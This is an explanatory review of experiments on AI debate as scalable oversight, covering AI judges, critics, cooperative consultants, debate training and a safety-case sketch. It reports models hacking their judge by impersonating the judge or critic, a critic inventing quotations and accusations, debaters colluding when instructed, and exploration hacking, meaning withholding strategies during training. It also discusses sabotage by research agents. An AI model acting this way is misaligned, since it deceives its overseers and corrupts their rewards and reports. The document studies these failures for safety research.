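Using AI models as judges also lets researchers measure the gap between judge and debaters by checking how often each solves the questions alone. But it can't show whether people would follow the same arguments or make the same mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges that imitated particular people were more accurate than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, most AI judges showed no significant gain from debates that helped human readers. Results with AI judges apply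 most directly where an AI model will do the judging, as it would in most training debates under the 2018 proposal.

### When the judge can see everything

The DeepMind team's debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

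Debate did less well when compared with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Showing the judge the article worked better still. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 improved after debate (p = .037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change (p = .1), and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so their arguments could add little to its own answer.

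The team also examined debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have chosen and the other opposed it. When a single consultant argued for its own choice unopposed, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts would be about as likely to reward a wrong answer as a right one. With an opponent, judges rejected many more wrong answers but also somewhat more right ones. When no information was hidden from the judge, overall accuracy was about the same with or without an opponent.

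### A critic that may agree

An opponent who must object will also object to correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that obligation. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic states whether the solution is correct and why. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The critic is told that it can lose by rejecting a correct solution as well as by endorsing a wrong one. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer explains its solution with no critic.

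The tasks were 976 programming problems, with solutions checked by running tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce exactly the right grid. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy if most solutions are correct. For correct solutions, F1 is 2h/(2h + e), where h is the number of correct solutions the judge labels correct and e is its total number of errors. F1 for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, using the number of wrong solutions the judge labels wrong, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of 37.8 per cent.

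The critic's lead in the table is calculated from the published results as its own macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a judge shown only the solution.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Critic's lead | Gain from debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 19 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
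| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 12 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −6 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |

Debate helped only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Being better at solving the problems wasn't enough. The larger gpt-oss model solved 68 per cent of them and the smaller one 59 per cent. The gap was about the same for the larger Qwen pair (74 and 65 per cent), but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

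Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge approved about 61 per cent of wrong solutions after consultancy and 33 per cent after debate, while it approved about 95 per cent of correct ones either way. If half of the solutions are correct, an approved solution has a 61 per cent chance of being correct after consultancy and a 74 per cent chance after debate.

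Part of this pair's gain came from instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example itself. With simpler instructions, the consultancy score rose from 69 to 77 and the debate score barely changed, so the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The critic helped little when the judge was equally capable. When Elasky and colleagues used the 122B model as judge, the gain was 3.3 points with the original instructions. With the simpler ones, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant (p = .12).

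Adding a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit. It made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening statement changed very little. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without those speeches 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The DeepMind team had also found no benefit from three rounds of debate over one. Replies might help more against a challenger rewarded for every successful attack. Elasky's critics had no reason to invent objections, and they wrongly rejected a correct solution in at most 11 per cent of all debates, so replies had few bad objections to correct.

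### Checking an objection or taking the critic's word

Elasky and colleagues think the judge must also check what the critic says. They had another AI model, Claude Opus, read transcripts and record whether judges did their own work before reaching a correct verdict. After debate, the judges that benefited had done their own work in 91 to 100 per cent of the cases reviewed, compared with 53 per cent for the smallest Qwen judge and 31 per cent for gpt-oss-20B. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82 per cent.

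One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of nodes and a given total branch size. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the problem's examples and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. The judge derived this minimum itself, then tried a three-node case that neither debater had used, and the program failed.

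In another problem, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule that printed 1 for zero, and it approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

The critic in the tree problem gave the judge something to verify. Once the judge had seen the program fail, the critic's honesty and skill no longer mattered. An objection that the judge can't or doesn't check is only testimony, and its value depends on how reliable the critic is. Goldman draws a similar distinction between a novice who can see that the evidence supports a conclusion and one who has to infer it from the experts' performance. If the challenger tells the engineer to "delete a message while the laptop is asleep, then wake it", she can verify the objection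 herself, but if she is told only that "the synchronisation design is unsound", she has to trust the challenger.

Verification helps a judge reject a claim more than it helps her accept one. A single failing case shows that the program is broken, and the engineer can run that case herself. A critic that agrees the program works can only report that it looked for faults and found none, and the engineer has to trust that report unless she repeats the search. So a defender's win may rest largely on the critic's testimony, even when the judge carefully checks every objection she hears.

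A critic's testimony can still be good evidence if the critic has a good record. The larger Qwen critic agreed with about 95 per cent of correct solutions and 27 per cent of wrong ones. If a solution has an even chance of being correct, this critic's agreement raises that chance to 78 per cent. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have scored about 86, slightly more than the 83 the real judge scored after debate.

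### Were the successful judges really checking?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave a less favourable account of these judges in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post they rewrote in June of that year. They write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite being told to verify the solution for itself. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when the critic was wrong.

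That drop doesn't prove that the judges accepted what their critics said without checking it. A judge that always copied its critic would score zero when the critic was wrong, and critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. Judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. But the scores partly support the post's reading, because the judges that benefited ended up within three points of their critics. If they had been checking, they should have corrected more of the critics' mistakes. The only judge that clearly outscored its critic was gpt-oss-20B, by 79 to 73, and the AI reviewer had found that it rarely checked anything, though no human had checked the reviewer's labels.

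The paper's five pairings are too few to show how much the judge's checking matters. In both pairings where debate failed, the critic had no useful lead and the judge checked less often, so either could explain the failures. Pairing a strong critic with a judge that never checks would separate the two explanations, but the paper has no such pairing.

The post adds three pairings on olympiad mathematics and reports gains from debate in five of eight pairings overall. The choice of comparison matters greatly. The last column gives the score of a judge that saw only the proposer's solution.

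| Mathematics pairing | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 69.0 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 74.6 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

Debate beat consultancy in all three rows, though the post doesn't count the last as a gain. It beat a judge that saw only the solution in just one row. Much of debate's apparent benefit in mathematics therefore comes from the harm done by consultancy's one-sided explanations, which, according to the post, led judges to agree with wrong solutions. On code and logic, debate beat both consultancy and the solution-only judge in the three pairings where it helped.

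A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by penalising judges that approve too often. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful pairings, and that every gain was significant. The commenter also objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and doesn't test adversarial debate. The authors agreed that it isn't adversarial.

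### When the answer key is wrong

Debate can look worse than it is if the answers used for marking are wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved 90 per cent of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the solution. An automated review then flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and the last day, which makes ten days for 1 to 10 January, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge approved them, but the programs failed the test.

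The paper left mathematics out because marking only the final answer can hide bad reasoning. In one trial debate, the critic accepted an unproved step, but the final answer was still right. For the post, the team corrected the labels of one mathematics set, which fixes wrong answer keys, but a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still counts as correct.

### Resolving the disagreement together

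Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, argue that competing to win leads debaters to mislead the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace the contest with cooperation. Two AI consultants with different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

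Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 cases from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. In every case, exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start, so picking between them at random would be right half the time. The table gives average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Format | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
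|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate was no better than picking a consultant at random. Cooperation beat debate with both pairs, but it beat two separate consultants only with GLM and Kimi. Overall, always trusting the better consultant would have worked slightly better than cooperation, if the judge had known which one that was.

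Cooperation seems to improve accuracy beyond what deferring to the stronger model would achieve. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on samples in which each consultant was right about half the time. Accuracy after cooperation was 60 to 77 per cent on two of the question sets, but only 34 to 52 per cent on the hardest, Humanity's Last Exam.

The judge contributed almost nothing. The consultants agreed in 607 of 619 completed cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of those. Accuracy is then approximately

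P(both end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right answer from the two. The consultants still disagreed in only 2 per cent of cases, so even a perfect judge could have added very little. The paper describes the judge as verifying the consensus, but a judge that accepts nearly every consensus, right or wrong, is relying on testimony.

When the consultants agree on a wrong answer, the one who began with the right answer has given it up. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It happened in about six in ten cases with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o-mini was right 39 per cent of the time after reading their cooperative exchange and 58 per cent after reading their separate arguments.

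They also prove that cooperation beats debate before a weak enough judge, provided the consultants' confidence is accurate. The proof guarantees that both consultants end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of their two Brier scores. But the experiment recorded even "high" confidence as 75 per cent, so β can't be lower than (1 − 0.75)², or 1/16, and the guarantee can't exceed 50 per cent. The theorem therefore can't explain cooperation's success in the experiment. With stronger judges, debate did about three or four points better than cooperation.

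Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that dishonest models would make both formats similarly vulnerable. But the formats would fail differently. If an honest consultant is talked out of the right answer, the judge sees two experts agree, whereas an honest debater with a fixed side keeps objecting, so the judge at least hears the objection. If both consultants wanted a broken change to the mail program to pass, they could agree that it was safe, but a debater rewarded for beating its opponent would have a reason to expose the fault.

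A critic that isn't rewarded for attacking may also miss more faults. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics endorsed between 22 and 53 per cent of the wrong solutions, depending on the pairing. Neither team tested whether critics rewarded for successful attacks would have caught more of the wrong solutions, or how many more false objections they would have raised.

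## Does training models to win debates make them truthful?

The 2018 proposal was mainly about training, but most experiments so far have used debaters that were not trained to debate. Training could improve the model's own answers, which is what a developer wants from it. It could also improve the judge's verdicts, which matter to anyone using a debate to decide whether a particular claim is true. These effects are separate, and in one experiment the answers got better while the verdicts got worse.

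### Learning to argue an assigned side

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate stories that the judge couldn't read. As in earlier experiments, each debater was assigned a side and could quote from the story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time.

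At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches and played out the debate after each. It then learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. The reward didn't depend on which answer was right. Even so, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained model debated than when two copies of the initial model did. Training a consultant the same way made no detectable difference to accuracy.

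The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as the initial ones. They also learned arguments that worked on other judges. Across stages of training, their win rates with the trained judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what swayed one particular judge.

Debaters' replies to each other added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent after reading arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. They were equally accurate after debates in which each side had only one turn and could not reply.

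This experiment can't show whether debate makes a model truthful, because the model argued whichever side the researchers assigned. Half the time it had to defend a wrong answer, and the training rewarded it for being persuasive either way.

### Training on a weaker judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team let the defender choose its own answers and measured whether those answers improved. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

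A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so with six of the eight votes she received 0.75 and he received 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 66 per cent of such problems by itself, and Alice's accuracy began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

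The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

| What determined Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on her solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the first and last rows, or 45 per cent. The team estimates a 99.87 per cent probability that debate really has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate also rests on only four training runs with debate and three without.

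After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell if she was training without Bob, even though her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters more than the peak itself, because a developer who has no correct answers to compare with can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop a training run that has no critic.

Without a critic, Alice learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in comments she added to her solutions. She did this in about 90 per cent of cases by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60 per cent. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

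The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects FN correct solutions and TN wrong ones. In this invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct both before and after Alice learns to hack the judge.

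| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC | Chance that an accepted solution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 87% |
| After | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 73% |

Alice's reward goes up although she solves no more problems. By the end, a solution the judge accepted is hardly more likely to be correct than one that nobody has judged. In the real experiment, MCC fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

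The experiment also suggests why hacking spreads so easily to new problems. A model rewarded for correct answers earned noticeably more reward on problems it had practised than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller for models rewarded by the judge. The team thinks this is because a judge tends to make the same errors whatever the question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some questions. If so, a coding agent that learned to fool its judge on a few code changes might soon be able to fool it on most of them.

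### Keeping the critic in check

Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In preliminary experiments, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. The team therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding them. The game then stayed balanced, although at 150 words Bob began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. A drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

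His instructions had little effect on what he learned. One version told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned him nothing. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Those quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes.

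Bob behaved worse when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. He made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply brought no advantage. Alice's replies were poor examples of honest argument, since she wrote in capitals and made accusations against Bob.

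Part of the difficulty was persuading the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when the team rewarded him for that directly, but he learned only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its vote too rarely, or its votes may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment in which the critic wasn't kept in check. The experiment used easier mathematics problems, with a Qwen3-30B model as both proposer and critic and a much weaker model as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate over training, and improved more than they did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it first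 agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from a single run of each kind, but they raise the question of how the solutions could improve while the verdicts got worse.

### Bad verdicts can still teach

This kind of training typically compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. If a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly every solution, all the scores fall, but some attempts can still score higher than others. The proposer can keep learning as long as correct solutions win even slightly more often than wrong ones.

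Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, similarly argues that the proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's doesn't, as long as the judge's signal is consistently informative on average.

Someone deciding whether to believe a single claim needs much more than this. As before, t is the share of correct claims that win and f is the share of wrong claims that win. Training depends on the difference, t − f, which it can average over a very large number of debates. Someone judging a single claim has only one verdict, and how far a win should move her depends on the ratio of t to f. The table shows both for some invented cases in which she starts out thinking the claim is 50 per cent likely to be correct.

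| Correct claims that win (t) | Wrong claims that win (f) | Advantage in training (t − f) | Her confidence after a win | Her confidence after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 91% | 48% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.02 | 56% | 49% |
| 98% | 96% | 0.02 | 51% | 33% |

In the third row, an onlooker learns almost nothing from a verdict. But after about 1,600 debates on correct solutions and the same number on wrong ones, the correct solutions' small advantage would be twice its standard error. The Qwen experiment ran 512 debates in every training step, so a proposer could plausibly learn from an advantage that no reader of a single debate would notice.

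The second row shows that a win can still be informative when the critic is harsh. If the judge rejects most correct claims but nearly all wrong ones, a win is strong evidence that a claim is correct, while a loss is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Losses became less informative in the Qwen experiment because the judge rejected so many correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiment without a critic, the judge accepted so many wrong ones that wins became less informative.

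If t falls below f, training rewards wrong answers. That could happen on one kind of question, such as what the log entry "sync complete" shows, while the average across all questions still looks good.

A win in a training debate may therefore give the engineer poor evidence about the change being debated, even if thousands of such debates have made the agent more reliable. She would learn more from how often the trained agent has been right about similar changes. To measure that, somebody has to check a sample of its claims without relying on the judge's verdicts.

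### Picking the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of the game produced the result. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment tried an alternative to training that leaves the models unchanged. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The game produced more than 50,000 pieces of text per question, at a cost of about $500.

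The researchers imitated training by favouring whatever the judge scored highly. Suppose N solutions are ranked by score, with rank N the highest. If we draw n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the highest-scoring one, the solution at rank r is chosen with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 2 per cent in a single random draw. The same method can favour the critiques that most damage a solution. Because n can differ for each player, the team could strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

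One experiment used 28 questions covering programming, formal proofs in the Lean language, and ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. Without a critic, favouring solutions the judge liked raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On programming and Lean proofs, the favoured solutions were correct less often, even though they won more often. Adding a critic countered this judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and the puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

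Strengthening the critic, or both the critic and the rebuttal, added little. In a follow-up analysis posted with the experiment, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but choosing the most damaging critique usually helped very little. The researchers call their result on critics inconclusive because they tested so few questions that they could have missed a modest benefit.

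The benefit varied from question to question. In one example of a successful critique, a program had to calculate how many random moves, on average, a walker needs to visit every point in a network. Suppose the network is a line of three points and the walker starts in the middle. The first move always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average, so the answer is 5, but the program's formula gives 6.

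One critic looked at this case, miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded that the formula matched it by accident. It still claimed that the formula must be wrong in general, but couldn't show a case where it failed, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. Another critique of the same program gave the answer as 4 and noted that the formula gives 6, which brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The program does fail on this input, so the judge reached the right verdict, but the figure of 4 it relied on was also wrong. A reward based on verdicts would reinforce this critique as strongly as one with the correct figure.

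In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, by contrast, critics that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than training with no critic, and the team concluded that Alice and Bob have to train together. Both findings could be right. Choosing among 50 finished solutions can't teach a model a trick that works on every question, so a fixed critic may be good enough for that. Over a long training run, though, Alice has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may only start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit a weaker one.

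### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

None of these experiments used a game designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play one, prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger assigns probabilities to the defender's sub-claims. The theory shows that a suitable estimator exists but leaves open whether training can find it.

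The experiment used questions about long stories. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and defended that claim against the estimator's probabilities. Both began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. At the end of a debate, more capable AI models stood in for the human judge and ruled on simple claims by majority vote. Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

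Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every sub-claim a probability close to 50 per cent.

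Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives and what models learn are structurally mismatched, and they don't attribute this to scale alone. Their evidence doesn't establish this conclusion. If the prover hardly changed how it played, the experiment can't show how the game would affect a prover that did learn. The debates were also short, with few sub-claims, so they didn't include the long chains of dependent steps that the protocol was designed for. The researchers didn't test obfuscated arguments separately.

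The set-up also departed from the theory, in which the estimator learns by competing with the prover for reward. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on true-or-false labels for the sub-claims, which should have been easier, and it still failed to learn reliable probabilities. That failure is stronger evidence of problems with the models and the labels than with the competition. Guan and Hou propose switching to claims that software can check exactly, and training the estimator on those before it faces a prover.

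### What a developer would have to show

Suppose debate training worked well in experiments. A developer would still need an argument that one particular system was safe to use. The sketch of such an argument by Buhl and colleagues, for an AI research agent that might sabotage research, has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
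2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because debate training continues on its real work.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim is hard to support because scores can stop rising for more than one reason. The debaters may have run out of better strategies, or better ones may exist that they never tried. A system could even deliberately avoid a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that withholds good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them.

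The argument therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One suggestion is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Others are to examine the models' internal workings, or to train a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap in their argument.

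An exploration guarantee is much less useful if the rewards are wrong. If a judge misreads "sync complete", a debater that thoroughly explored ways to win would be more likely to discover that it could exploit her mistake.

### Debaters that work together

Both debaters are usually copies of one model, so they might collude. For example, the coding agent and its challenger might both know about a fault in shared mailboxes and not mention it. They could still appear to argue fiercely about sleeping laptops, and the engineer would never hear about the fault.

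The rewards discourage debaters from colluding to hide a fault, because a challenger that exposed it would probably win. If the challenger mentions the fault even once in a thousand debates, training can reinforce that behaviour and make it more common. But if the challenger never mentions it, training has nothing to reinforce, and the collusion is a form of exploration hacking that an exploration guarantee would have to rule out.

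*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the nearest experimental test. With the weakened judge, the team told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to steer the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant supporting Alice whenever she was wrong. At first Bob often missed her blatant errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. Training broke up this collusion, as Alice abandoned her instructions and solved problems about as accurately as usual. But Bob went on inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable than in ordinary debates.

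The researchers describe this as a relatively mild test. The models sometimes ignored the instructions in their prompt, and training could reinforce the better behaviour that resulted. A model that had learned to mislead on its own might do so more consistently.

Copies of the model could collude outside the debate too. Buhl and colleagues worry that the model trained to predict human verdicts might deliberately misrepresent those verdicts, perhaps in collusion with the system it judges. They also consider whether copies of the agent could coordinate across separate research tasks without exchanging messages, because they all run on the same underlying system.

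### Where a few errors are tolerable

The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before retraining corrects the system. The research agent in the sketch works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a single research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They also train a version of the model to check the paper, hold several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes all of them.

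The developers then estimate how many bad actions the agent would need to carry out effective sabotage. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in each session and 1 per cent are bad, an average of ten per session. If sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, an average session falls well short. But the developers also have to limit the errors within each session, because an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 sessions could mean 99 perfect sessions and one in which every action was bad. They can't assume that the errors are spread evenly, since the sketch treats every error as if an adversary had chosen it.

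The engineer's decision is low-stakes if she can release the change to a few hundred users and undo it when something goes wrong, since one mistaken approval then does little harm. A fault that permanently deletes messages from millions of accounts within an hour would make the decision high-stakes.

### Which assumptions the experiments test

The training experiments bear on the first two claims much more than on the others.

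| What the developer has to show | Closest training experiment | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Training settles down | DeepMind's debates between earlier and later versions | Neither player improved consistently after about 40% of training |
| Training works for prover-estimator debate, the game the sketch has in mind | Guan and Hou | Small models learned almost nothing |
| The debaters don't hold back | DeepMind's models with instructions to mislead | Alice stopped following the instructions, but Bob went on misleading the judge |
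| Playing well means being right | DeepMind's mathematics debates | Accuracy rose, but less than with correct answers as the reward |
| The judge has few systematic errors | Experiments with AI judges | Debaters exploited the judge's errors |
| The error rate stays low in use | None | |
| Errors can't add up to serious harm | None | |

For the first row, the DeepMind team compared each version of Alice and Bob with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in the same training run. This can show that both have stopped improving, but it doesn't guarantee exploration because it can't reveal a strategy that neither has tried.

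The new problems in that experiment were a random half of the collection that the training problems came from, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model would be as accurate on a different kind of work. The researchers also measured only whether the final answer was correct, so a model could score well despite faulty reasoning.

No human judged any of the debates in these training experiments. Arnesen and colleagues trained their AI judge on human verdicts, but people might fall for different tricks than the model does. The sketch also depends on people making few systematic errors on the questions debaters bring to them, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts to establish.

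The error rates are also far higher than the fourth claim allows. At best, the debate-trained Alice was wrong on about a quarter of the mathematics problems. A research agent with the same error rate would make about 250 errors in a session of 1,000 actions, and the developer would have to show that these errors couldn't sabotage the research even if each were as harmful as possible.
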